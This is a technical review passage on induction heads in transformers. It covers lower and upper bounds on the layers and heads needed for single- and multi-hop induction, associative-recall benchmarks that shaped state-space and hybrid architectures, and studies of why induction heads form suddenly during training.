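Bob still has to calculate the transformer's last output without seeing Alice's tokens. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which splits into two parts:

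output = (A + B) / (Z_A + Z_B)

Z_A is the sum of the unnormalized attention weights on Alice's positions (2, 4 and 6 in the example), and A is the sum of the value vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight. Z_B and B are the same sums for Bob's positions and the final "?". In a one-layer model, the weight and value at a position depend only on the token there, the position number and the final token. Both players know the final token, so Alice can calculate Z_A and A alone, and Bob can do the same for Z_B and B.

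The weights are exponentials and can be enormous, so Alice sends the average A/Z_A, which is a vector of m numbers, and the logarithm of Z_A. Sanford and colleagues show that if she rounds these numbers to 3p binary places, Bob's result is off by at most 2⁻ᵖ. That is too little to matter to a model that works with p bits of precision. For h heads, the whole message takes at most C·h·m·p bits, where C is a constant. Since no message shorter than r bits can work,

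h · m · p ≥ r/C = (n − 1)/(2C)

The number of heads times the embedding dimension times the precision must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the sequence.

The proof holds however a head computes its queries, keys and values, and however the model turns the heads' output into a token, so a more powerful MLP after the attention layer would not help. A second attention layer does help, because after the first layer the vector at position 4 can include a record of the ? at position 3. Only Bob knows that token, so Alice can no longer compute her part of the sum alone. The "smeared key" of Olsson and colleagues, which allowed one-layer models to form induction heads, avoids the bound in the same way, by mixing Bob's tokens into the keys at Alice's positions.

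The theorem describes how a model's size must grow with sequence length, but it reveals little about any particular small model. For a model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits of precision, the product is 147,456. Even if C were 1, the inequality would rule out only sequences longer than about 295,000 tokens. Yet the one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues formed no induction heads on texts of 512 tokens. Real heads compute their keys with a linear map, which is much weaker than the arbitrary functions allowed in the proof. Training may also fail to find a solution that exists.

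### A small two-layer solution

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Alberto Bietti and colleagues (2023) constructed a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer, that performs the task. Its embedding dimension stays constant as the sequence length n grows, and the precision it needs grows only as log n. Doubling the sequence length therefore requires about one more bit of precision, whereas a one-layer model has to double in size. They also found it difficult to train one-layer models on a version of the task, while two-layer models learned it.

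A fixed number of dimensions is enough for any sequence length n because a position can be stored as an angle. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) store position i as the cosine and sine of the angle 2πi/n. To find the preceding token, position i uses the angle of position i − 1 as its query. The dot product with the key at i − 1 is exactly 1, and with any other key it is at most cos(2π/n). The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n², but multiplying all scores by a large enough number makes the softmax put almost all its weight on the right position. Distinguishing such close scores requires log n bits. The second layer then attends to the most recent position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token.

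### Matching longer patterns

An induction head matches a single token. In many sequences, the next token depends on several preceding ones. The standard description of this is a Markov chain of order k, in which the last k tokens determine the probabilities of the next. If a model has to learn those probabilities from its prompt, a good method is to find every earlier place where the last k tokens occurred and count which tokens came next.

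Nived Rajaraman and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers on Markov Data* that longer patterns do not require more layers. With enough training, transformers of fixed depth with one head per layer predicted well even as the order k, the number of previous tokens that the next token depends on, grew. They also proved that attention alone can do this with a number of layers proportional to log k, and that three layers are enough for any order when the model also has the other standard components.

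*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduced this to two layers with one head each. At each position, the construction uses a summary of the previous k tokens as the key and a summary of the latest k tokens, including the current one, as the query. An earlier position matches if its key describes the same tokens as the current query. An MLP can turn a position's key summary into its query summary by dropping the token k places back and adding the current one, so the model does not need another attention layer for this step.

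Two layers are also necessary for a small model, at least for chains of order one. The sequence in the INDEX proof contains only one earlier ?, so counting all matches gives the same answer as finding the latest one, and the lower bound still applies.

### Following several hops

Chains of lookups do require more depth. Sanford and colleagues illustrate k-hop induction, in which the model looks up each answer in turn, with the sequence

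b a e b c a b e b d e a

The last token is "a". The previous "a" is at position 6 and is followed by "b", so the one-hop answer is "b". For the second hop, the model starts from that "b" at position 7, goes back to the previous "b" at position 4, and answers "c".

A transformer can follow k hops without using a separate layer for each, because it processes all positions at the same time. After two layers, every position stores the destination one hop away. In the third layer, each position attends to that destination and copies the destination stored there, which is two hops from the original position. The fourth layer does the same with two-hop destinations and reaches four hops. Each further layer doubles the distance.

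If k is not a power of two, the model combines power-of-two hops that add up to k. For example, it makes five hops from four hops and one hop. This method works with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a 16-hop task, 6 layers are enough, each with one head and a constant embedding dimension.

To see whether training finds such solutions, Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on random sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Each model had to handle every number of hops from 0 to 16. All the experiments ran on a laptop.

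| Layers | Most hops the construction allows | Most hops learned with small error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 31 | 16 (the most tested) |

The trained models did not handle every case the construction covers, but their range also doubled with each layer. Their attention patterns also resembled the construction's, with heads in later layers attending to positions several hops away. Width could partly replace depth, since a model with twice as many heads and dimensions performed about as well as one with an extra layer. The short sequences and small alphabet probably made this easier.

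### Layers as rounds of communication

Sanford and colleagues studied whether fewer layers could be enough by comparing transformers with massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of systems that split a large dataset across many machines. Each machine can hold only a small part of the input. In each round, the machines do any amount of local computation and then exchange a limited number of messages. Theorists measure a problem's difficulty by the number of rounds it takes.

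A transformer works in a similar way. Its positions act like machines, its MLPs do the local computation, and attention delivers the messages. Sanford and colleagues proved that each model can simulate the other:

- A transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate a protocol with R rounds. If each machine has memory of size N^δ for an input of length N, the transformer's width grows roughly as N^{4δ}, so the result is useful only when δ is below 1/4.
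- A protocol can simulate a transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L, provided that the transformer's width times its number of heads grows more slowly than N. It needs about N² machines, because a separate machine handles each pair of positions.

Because of these overheads, the correspondence is close but not exact. Theorists can still use it to transfer results in both directions. For example, a known parallel algorithm implies that a transformer can find the connected parts of a graph with a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the largest distance between two connected points.

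Lower bounds also transfer, but the main one, the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, is unproven. It states that machines with memory of size N^δ, for δ below 1, need at least on the order of log N rounds to determine whether a graph is one cycle of N points or two separate cycles of N/2 points.

Sanford and colleagues showed that a shallow transformer for k-hop induction would contradict this conjecture. They start with a graph of k points and write each edge as a block of nine tokens, arranged so that two hops move along one edge. They repeat the list of blocks k/2 times so that the next edge always appears earlier in the sequence. After k hops, the model has moved k/2 steps around the graph, which brings it back to its starting point if there are two cycles and to the opposite side if there is one. A transformer that computed the answer in very few layers would give a parallel protocol with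 very few rounds.

If the conjecture is true, the depth must grow at least in proportion to log k. This holds when k grows as a power of N no larger than √N and the width times the number of heads grows more slowly than k.

The conjecture is still open. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) marks predictions about graph connectivity in this model as dependent on an unproved assumption. Protocols with a constant number of rounds can simulate every circuit in NC¹, a class of shallow circuits. A proof of the conjecture would therefore place the cycle problem outside NC¹, which would be a major result.

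The conjecture is a different assumption from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. An OpenAI system refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described that month in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT". Neither refutation affects the lower bound for k-hop induction, because the conjecture concerns only how many rounds of communication many small machines need to solve the cycle problem, which a single computer can solve quickly.

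### Bounds without a conjecture

Some limits do not depend on unproved assumptions. One concerns chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate tokens before its answer. Sanford and colleagues used pointer chasing to prove that a one-layer transformer must write at least k such tokens to solve k-hop induction, unless the product of its width, number of heads and precision grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶. The same technique gives limits for recurrent networks and for several substitutes for attention that need less computation.

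*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, 2025) proved the first unconditional lower bound for multi-layer decoder-only transformers, which are models like GPT where each position cannot attend to later ones. For any fixed L, a model with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length to apply L functions one after another. A much smaller model is enough if it has L + 1 layers.

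This is consistent with the doubling method, which performs 16 hops in 6 layers, because the tasks differ. Chen, Peng and Wu also show that an encoder, in which positions can see later ones too, needs exponentially fewer layers for a task that is hard for decoders. The difficulty therefore comes from the restriction to earlier positions. Every hop in k-hop induction leads backward, so the restriction does not prevent doubling. Their theorem therefore does not replace the conditional bound for k-hop induction.

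Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that a single attention layer without an MLP needs at least m heads for m-hop induction, even with unlimited width and precision.

The proof starts with parity, the problem of deciding whether a list of bits has an odd number of ones. Suppose k heads could compute the parity of k + 1 bits. Each head contributes a fraction to the difference between the scores for the answers 0 and 1. Multiplying by all the denominators, which are positive, turns this difference into a polynomial F(x) with the same sign. Every term of F is a product of k factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit, so every term is independent of at least one of the k + 1 bits.

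We can now add up F(x) over all possible inputs, with a plus sign when the parity is even and a minus sign when it is odd. Changing a bit that a term ignores leaves the term the same but reverses its sign in the sum, so the contributions cancel and the total is zero. But if the model were always right, no contribution would be negative and some would be positive, so the total would be positive. This is a contradiction, so k heads are not enough. The result is exact, since Rajaraman and colleagues also construct a layer that computes the parity of k bits with k heads.

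They then write parity problems as induction problems. To find the parity of two bits x₀ and x₁, take the sequence

a x₀ b (1 − x₀) ? s ?

where s is "a" if x₁ is 0 and "b" if x₁ is 1. If both bits are 1, this becomes a 1 b 0 ? b ?. The first hop from the final ? leads to "b", and the second leads to 0, which is the correct parity. One head cannot compute the parity of two bits, so one head cannot solve two-hop induction either.

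For the ordinary one-hop task, this bound requires only one head, so it doesn't rule out any one-layer model. The INDEX argument is stronger there because it also accounts for width and precision and holds for any computation after the attention layer. For several hops, Rajaraman and colleagues leave a large gap between the bound and the best known one-layer solutions, in which the number of heads grows exponentially with the number of hops.

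### Do trained models follow the theory?

All these results concern expressivity, meaning what some setting of the weights can compute. Altabaa and colleagues tested how well such results predict what models learn. They compared seven theories of transformers on a common set of tasks, including induction with one, two and three hops.

In the first experiment, four-layer models were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 tokens from a four-letter alphabet and tested on new sequences of the same length. A task counted as solved if at least one of five training runs got 90% of the way from the accuracy of the best constant guess to perfect accuracy. The models solved one-hop induction even at 256 tokens. They solved two-hop induction only at 8 tokens and never solved three-hop induction, although three layers are enough for both.

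A second experiment trained models on sequences of up to 32 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 256. It covered 27 combinations of model size (two, four or eight layers) and method of encoding positions. On one-hop induction, five combinations produced a model that worked at every length. Methods that encode the distance between tokens succeeded, while many others failed. None of the 27 combinations produced a model that worked at every length on two or three hops.

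Five of the theories had classified all three tasks as easy. The exception was C-RASP, a small programming language that can move information between positions only by counting how many earlier positions meet some condition. C-RASP programs translate into transformers whose heads attend equally to all earlier positions, and such heads cannot select a position by its content. Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP cannot express even one-hop induction, so the theory predicted that the task would be hard, which was wrong.

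C-RASP nevertheless agreed with 16 of the 19 results on sequences of the training length, more than any other theory. Two of those matches were two-hop and three-hop induction, which C-RASP predicts are hard, but the same reasoning gives the wrong prediction for one-hop induction. Matching many results is therefore weak evidence that a theory's explanation is right.

Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With reasoning turned off, none could reliably solve even the one-hop task at 128 tokens. A model with induction heads could still fail here, because each of the four letters occurs about 32 times in such a sequence, followed by different letters at different times. A head that attends to all the matches would mix these continuations, but the correct answer is the latest one. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved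 all three tasks at this length.

The failures at two and three hops seem to conflict with the 2024 experiments, in which four-layer models learned up to four hops. Both sets of experiments used the same alphabet and method of generating sequences, but the training was very different.

| | Sanford and colleagues | Altabaa and colleagues, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100,000 | 2,048 |
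| Sequences per step | 32 | 256 |
| Different training sequences | New ones at every step | At most 65,536 |
| Positions with a correct answer to learn from | All | Only the last |
| Hops per model | A mixture from 0 to 16 | One fixed number |

Over a full run, the 2024 models trained on about 320 million answers, and the 2026 models on about half a million. The mixture of tasks probably also helped. A model that has learned one hop has the first part of the circuit for two hops, whereas a model trained only on three-hop answers gets no training signal for finding the earlier steps.

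Another task in the 2026 study supports this explanation. Small transformers trained only on the final answer failed to learn whether a given edge appeared in a list, but they could learn it when every edge in the list had its own label. The version with more labels also moved the question to the start of the input, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. Confirming the explanation for k-hop induction itself would take an experiment that changes the amount of training, the number of labeled positions and the mixture of hops one at a time.

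## Did the induction task influence the design of new architectures?

From 2022 on, researchers who wanted a more efficient replacement for attention used the induction task to find out what their models lacked, and some built new layers specifically to pass it.

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. While generating text, the model must also keep the keys and values of everything it has read. A recurrent model instead reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size. State-space models are a family of recurrent models with a simple update rule:

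xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at position i, xᵢ is the state and yᵢ is the output. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. By 2022 these models did well on audio and time series but trailed transformers on language.

### H3 and the missing abilities

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tested two-layer models on two small tasks. In the induction task, a special token appears once in a 30-token sequence and again at the end, and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then a key such as "a", and must answer "2".

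| Model | Induction (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 (the new layer) | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Associative recall is older than mechanistic interpretability. *Retrievit* (2026), a study of retrieval in hybrid models, traces the use of associative recall as a test for recurrent networks to 2014. But Fu and colleagues chose their recall tests because Olsson and colleagues had linked recall to in-context learning.

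From the failures, Fu and colleagues concluded that state-space models lacked two abilities: remembering the token that comes after a particular event, and comparing tokens at different positions. Their H3 layer adds both:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

Q, K and V are linear functions of the input, as in attention, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Suppose the layer has to remember that "a" was followed by "3". The shift component supplies the previous token. If that token was "a", the first multiplication passes "3" to the diagonal component, which stores it for the rest of the sequence. The second multiplication outputs it when "a" appears again. The shift component plays the role of a previous-token head, and the second multiplication plays the role of an induction head.

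The new layer, H3, also helped with real text. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. At about 125 million parameters, H3 scored 21.0 on a web-text dataset, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid with two attention layers and H3 elsewhere scored 19.6, better than the transformer. But a hybrid with Gated State Spaces instead of H3 scored 19.8, even though that layer had done badly on both tests. Once a model has some attention, the other layers' recall seems to matter much less.

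### Mamba's million-token test

Mamba, a state-space model that Gu and Dao (2023) introduced in *Mamba*, lets the current token control the update. In its simplest form,

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

where hₜ is the state and the gate gₜ, a number between 0 and 1, depends on the token xₜ. A gate near 0 keeps the memory and ignores the token, while a gate near 1 overwrites the memory.

Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba with 74,000 parameters on induction sequences of 256 tokens. Its accuracy was 100% at every length they tested, up to 1,048,576 tokens, about 4,000 times the training length. The best attention model scored 99.6% at 512 tokens but 67.6% at 1,024, and the attention models ran out of memory beyond 16,384.

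This is a strong result about ignoring irrelevant tokens, but the task requires very little memory. The alphabet had 16 symbols, so a model could store the latest successor of every symbol in 16 × 4 = 64 bits, no matter how long the sequence was. Real text has far more possible keys.

### Zoology and recall in real text

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that models could pass the older tests and still predict text less well than attention models. They trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data. The alternatives to attention were mostly gated convolutions, such as H3, which combine fixed filters over earlier tokens with multiplication. The best of these could solve the older version of associative recall almost perfectly, but they trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity.

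To locate the gap, Arora and colleagues singled out tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same text, such as the second "Rice" in a passage about Tim Rice. They left out pairs that were common in the training data, because a model could have memorized those. The remaining recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a convolutional Hyena model 20 times its size.

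The older test had one question per sequence, always at the end, and usually a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols. Arora and colleagues replaced it with multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which has several questions at varying positions and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", for example, the model might have to give the values for A, C, F, E and B. Their formal definition is the same as the theorists' induction task, except that it doesn't specify which earlier occurrence counts.

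On MQAR, two-layer gated convolutions needed a width at least as large as the sequence length to exceed 90% accuracy. Attention solved the task at every sequence length up to 512 with a width of 64.

### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

The counting argument behind the one-layer proof also explains why recurrent models struggle with many key-value pairs. If a model reads r keys with one-bit values and any key may be queried later, its state must contain at least r bits.

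Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues proved in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) that any recurrent model needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the input length to solve MQAR. Attention's memory also grows with the input, because it keeps all the earlier keys and values.

The sequence that a one-layer transformer fails on is easy for a recurrent model, which only has to store the one bit after the first "?". In experiments, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that a one-layer Mamba could learn MQAR, while a one-layer transformer did no better than guessing. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) reports a similar result for a task in which a key's value depends on a separate context token. Most recurrent models nearly solve this task with one layer, but the transformer needs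 two.

Copying a whole string is the most demanding case. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) considered random strings of L tokens from an alphabet of D symbols. A model whose state has fewer than L log₂ D − 1 bits gets more than half of them wrong, because too many strings lead to the same state. A two-layer transformer with width proportional to n log D can copy strings of any length up to Dⁿ. It finds where the last n tokens occurred earlier and outputs the token that followed them, so it can fail only if the string repeats a run of n tokens.

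A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could in principle store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the bound alone doesn't predict failure on short texts. Jelassi and colleagues therefore also tested models. Transformers with about 160 million parameters needed a hundredth as many examples to learn to copy as the best recurrent model did. In another experiment, models had to find a short key in a string and output what followed it. Recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training when they were given the key after the string, but they generalized perfectly when they were given it first, because they could discard everything that didn't match.

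They also compared Mamba with Pythia, a series of transformers trained on the same text. The prompt contained a list of names and phone numbers, followed by a question about one name. When the list had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion), although Mamba models generally had lower perplexity than Pythia models of the same size.

The theoretical gap between recurrent models and transformers is larger when induction takes several hops. Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent model, Mamba included, needs at least k layers for k-hop induction unless its width grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is the sequence length. A transformer needs only about log₂ k layers. The theorem is less useful for particular models because k⁶ grows so quickly. For 16 hops, k⁶ is nearly 17 million, so the width needed to avoid the k-layer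 requirement is tiny unless the sequence is extremely long.

Some of the measured gap also came from poor tuning. In more than 3,000 training runs, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba and Hyena learned MQAR only within a narrow range of learning rates. The 2023 study tried four learning rates and could have missed that range. With better tuning, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width. A low score can therefore reflect training difficulty instead of a lack of memory. This result is consistent with the lower bound, which counts bits of state rather than dimensions.

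### Hybrids designed around recall

The recall tests gave designers a reason to restore some attention. Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a simple convolutional model with about 360 million parameters and lowered its perplexity from 11.01 to 8.59, better than the transformer's 9.44. When they restricted attention to tokens that had already occurred in the text, perplexity was 9.54, so most of the benefit remained. With attention at randomly chosen tokens, it was 12.94. This is good evidence that the convolutional model lacked recall in particular.

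Their 2024 architecture, Based, started from the tradeoff between recall and memory. It combines linear attention, a cheaper variant with a fixed-size state, with exact attention over a short window of recent tokens. Linear attention reaches far back but is too imprecise to shift information by one token, which the window does well. Arora and colleagues compared models with about 1.3 billion parameters:

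| Model | Perplexity | Information retrieval, FDA (%) | Common-sense tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 73.2 | 47.6 |
| Based | 7.43 | 24.4 | 46.7 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 12.9 | 46.8 |

The three models have nearly the same perplexity and common-sense scores but differ sharply on retrieval. This may be why perplexity alone gave less reason to build hybrids. When Gu and Dao alternated Mamba layers with attention, perplexity improved only slightly.

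By 2025, recall was one of the main criteria for comparing hybrids. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models trained with the same data and settings. Hybrids that ran Mamba and attention in sequence had better recall in short contexts, while those that ran them in parallel did better in long ones. Averaging the two outputs worked well for common-sense questions but poorly for recall, which needed a trained way of combining them. These are all research models with at most a few billion parameters, so they don't show how much recall tests influenced larger commercial hybrids.

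### Changing attention itself

Other researchers kept attention but tried to reduce the computation it requires. Sanford and colleagues had shown that models using either of two common shortcuts, compressing the attention matrix or limiting attention mostly to nearby tokens, cannot solve k-hop induction with few layers. In *Fast attention mechanisms*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) proved that a third approach can solve it with close to the minimum possible depth. Their method sorts keys into buckets with a hash function that tends to put similar vectors together. Each query then looks only in its own buckets and averages the values there. The computation grows more slowly than the square of the sequence length, and the model can still find a match anywhere in the sequence. Small models also learned the task approximately.

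A 2026 proposal from the chip company Qualcomm addresses the one-layer limit directly. Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, replace each key with

kⱼ + γ(kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁)

and change the queries in the same way, where γ is a fixed number. This gets round the one-layer proof in the same way as the "smeared key" of 2022. Okpekpe and Orvieto got a one-layer transformer to solve MQAR by adding a simple convolution, which also mixes neighboring tokens.

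The results for the new operator are mixed. In a twelve-layer model with 91 million parameters, induction formed in all three runs with γ = 0.8, after 717 steps on average. Without the change, it formed in two of three runs and took 2,700 steps. Since a twelve-layer model can form induction heads without the change, the gain is in speed. On a version of the task with varying distances, very small models did best with no change. Maitra and colleagues also found that changing only the keys gave higher accuracy than changing both keys and queries (94.9% against 81.1%), which makes the useful part look even more like the 2022 version.

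### Do better scores mean better language models?

Designers can tune a model to a synthetic task without improving it on language. Gated convolutions had already passed the older recall test while still failing to recall names in ordinary text. Mamba likewise scored perfectly on the induction task but not on phone-book lookup. Lee and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a synthetic search task often raises recall but harms other abilities.

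Some evidence also suggests that progress on the harder tests carries over to natural text. *Memory by Design* (2026) introduces a recurrent layer that does well on MQAR, then measures its recall of rare token pairs in Wikipedia text. Two versions of the layer beat the recurrent models they were built from, with competitive perplexity, although attention remained best.

Overall language quality is harder to predict from recall. Across their 17 models, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between recall and language modeling, compared with 0.81 between common-sense reasoning and language modeling. Because recall and perplexity are only loosely related, a recall test is most useful for catching a weakness that perplexity hides. Lee and colleagues measured recall on eight existing datasets, not MQAR, so their result doesn't show how well a synthetic test predicts either recall or perplexity.

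Designers still rely on such tests because they are quick and need little compute. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) begins its evaluation with MQAR. On 128 pairs, the new design scored 90.3%, compared with 48.5% for Mamba-2 and 99.4% for a transformer. But *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes basic associative recall as too easy to separate similar models, and instead uses a phone-book task in which each name and number spans several tokens.

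Changing the training data can also improve recall. Lee and colleagues continued training existing models on text with paraphrased sentences. Recall rose an average of 12.7 points more than with DeciMamba, a modification of Mamba's architecture, and common-sense reasoning declined little or not at all.

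## Why do induction heads form suddenly during training?

Most explanations start from the idea that an induction head depends on several parts, each of which does little to lower the loss until the others work. A previous-token head copies information about the preceding token into each position, but this doesn't help until a later head uses it. The later head matches the current token against that information, so it can't work until the previous-token head does. Training changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would lower the loss, so the parts improve slowly while they are all weak.

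In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Aaditya Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which three vectors affect the loss only through their product. With single numbers instead of vectors, and a target of 1, the loss is

L = ½ (1 − abc)²

Gradient descent raises a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.01, this rate starts at about 0.0001, and they take about 90 units of time to reach 0.1 but only about 8 more to reach 0.5. The loss therefore barely moves for most of the run and then drops. If b and c are fixed at 1, a rises at the rate 1 − a, and the loss falls smoothly with no plateau.

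The three numbers in this example grow together, but the parts of an induction head don't, because one part is slightly useful even without the others.

### Learning from the output backward

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) designed a task that requires both general knowledge and information from the prompt. They generated text from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare's works, but in each sequence a few "trigger" characters were always followed by characters chosen for that sequence alone. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, a two-layer transformer predicted the character after a trigger with over 99% accuracy from the trigger's second occurrence onward.

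To see what each part had learned, the team treated weight matrices as associative memories. A matrix can store the rule "input i leads to output j" as a product of two vectors:

W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

Here uᵢ is the input, vⱼ the output, and αᵢⱼ the strength of their association. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so multiplying W by uᵢ returns the outputs stored for i, plus a little noise. An induction head needs three such memories. The first links each position to the one before it, the second links each token to the record that marks it as the previous token, and the third links the token the head attends to with that token's logit.

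Bietti and colleagues froze some of these matrices for the first 300 training steps. The attention matrices learned nothing unless the output matrix had learned first, but the output matrix could learn while attention was still spread evenly over the whole sequence. This is possible because the character that followed a trigger earlier is certain to appear in the context, while other characters appear only at their usual rate, so even an average over all positions gives a weak signal about the right answer.

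Once the output matrix works, attending to the right position raises the right logit, and only then do the attention matrices receive a useful gradient. It was easier to learn the second layer's attention before the first layer's than the reverse. For a simplified model with unlimited data, the team proved that three gradient steps are enough to form an induction head: one on the output matrix, one on the second layer's attention, and one on the first layer's. The proof shows that a useful gradient exists at each step, but because it trains the matrices separately, we can infer little from it about how long an ordinary training run takes.

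### From single tokens to pairs

The evenly spread attention of early training is also a way of making predictions, though a poor one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains of order one. Every sequence came from a new chain, so the model had to estimate the next-token probabilities from the sequence itself. The best estimate that token j follows token i is close to

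(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where cᵢⱼ is how often j has followed i so far, Nᵢ is how often anything has followed i, and k is the number of different tokens. If there are three tokens and i has been followed once by the first, never by the second and three times by the third, the estimates are 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. An induction head that attends equally to all earlier matches can supply these counts.

The models reached this solution in stages. At first they gave every token the same probability. Then they predicted tokens by how often each had appeared in the sequence, ignoring order. Finally, the loss dropped rapidly as they switched to counting pairs. Research using the local learning coefficient, a measure of how degenerate the loss is around a solution, also divides transformer training into stages.

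Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the middle stage slows learning. Models trained on chains where counts of single tokens were uninformative learned to count pairs sooner, even when tested on the original chains. This seems to conflict with the finding that learning under evenly spread attention prepares the rest of the circuit. Both could be true. Evenly spread attention can teach the output matrix which logit belongs to which token, while the single-token counts lead the model to a solution it later has to unlearn.

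Their analysis of a simplified model also predicted that, on the way to the right solution, the first layer would develop a preference for looking back an odd number of tokens, although only looking back by one is useful. Real transformers trained on the task did the same. This is better evidence for the theory than the stages themselves, because the team had already seen the stages. However, *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the study assumes unlimited training data.

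This doesn't explain why the first layer learns to attend to the previous token in particular. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) studied a more general task in which each position depends on at most one earlier position, its parent. The pattern of parents is the same in every sequence, but the model has to learn it. They proved that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer stores this pattern in the first attention layer.

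The proof uses the fact that, for each pair of positions, the gradient of the first layer's attention measures their mutual information, or how much knowing one token reveals about the other. Anything a more distant ancestor reveals about a token must pass through its parent, and information can be lost but not gained along the way, so the parent gets the largest gradient. In a Markov chain the parent is the previous token, so the first layer becomes a previous-token head. In experiments, Nichani and colleagues found that trained transformers also recovered many other patterns.

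### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

The studies above infer the dependence between parts from theory or from freezing matrices. Singh and colleagues tested it more directly with a method they call clamping. At every training step, they replaced part of the model's internal activity with ideal values and let the rest learn.

In their task, the model is given two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matches one of them. It must output the matching image's label. The labels are random in each sequence, so memorizing them doesn't help. Accuracy first plateaued at 50%, when the models had learned to choose one of the two labels in the context but not how to tell which was correct. It then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

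For the clamping experiments, they kept only one head in the second layer.

| Part held at ideal values | Part still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| First layer's attention only | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
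| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The sudden drop disappeared only when a single part was left to learn, as in the toy model. The circuit therefore has three interacting parts: the first layer, matching queries to keys, and copying the label to the output. Earlier explanations had focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

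Each part also depends on different properties of the data. Matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of characters, and copying took much longer when there were more labels, but neither change slowed the other part. Both changes delayed the sudden drop. Singh and colleagues suggest that language models with large vocabularies may form induction heads later for the same reason, though they tested only small models on this one task.

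The full model also forms more induction heads than the task requires. It has eight heads in the second layer, and removing any one except the strongest had almost no effect. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, even though that head reached 98% accuracy on its own. Each of the eight could learn the task alone, but more slowly. A test that removes one head at a time, such as the main ablation experiment in the 2022 paper, can therefore underestimate how much each head contributes when several do the same job.

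### How formation time grows with context length

Earlier proofs had relied on training the parts in separate stages, so Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) wanted a theory of ordinary training in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their task is similar to Singh's, but with N item-label pairs in the context. For a simplified two-layer model with unlimited data and all weights starting at zero, they proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these mattered, corresponding to the first layer's attention, the matching and the output. When the team let only these three change, the loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly sooner.

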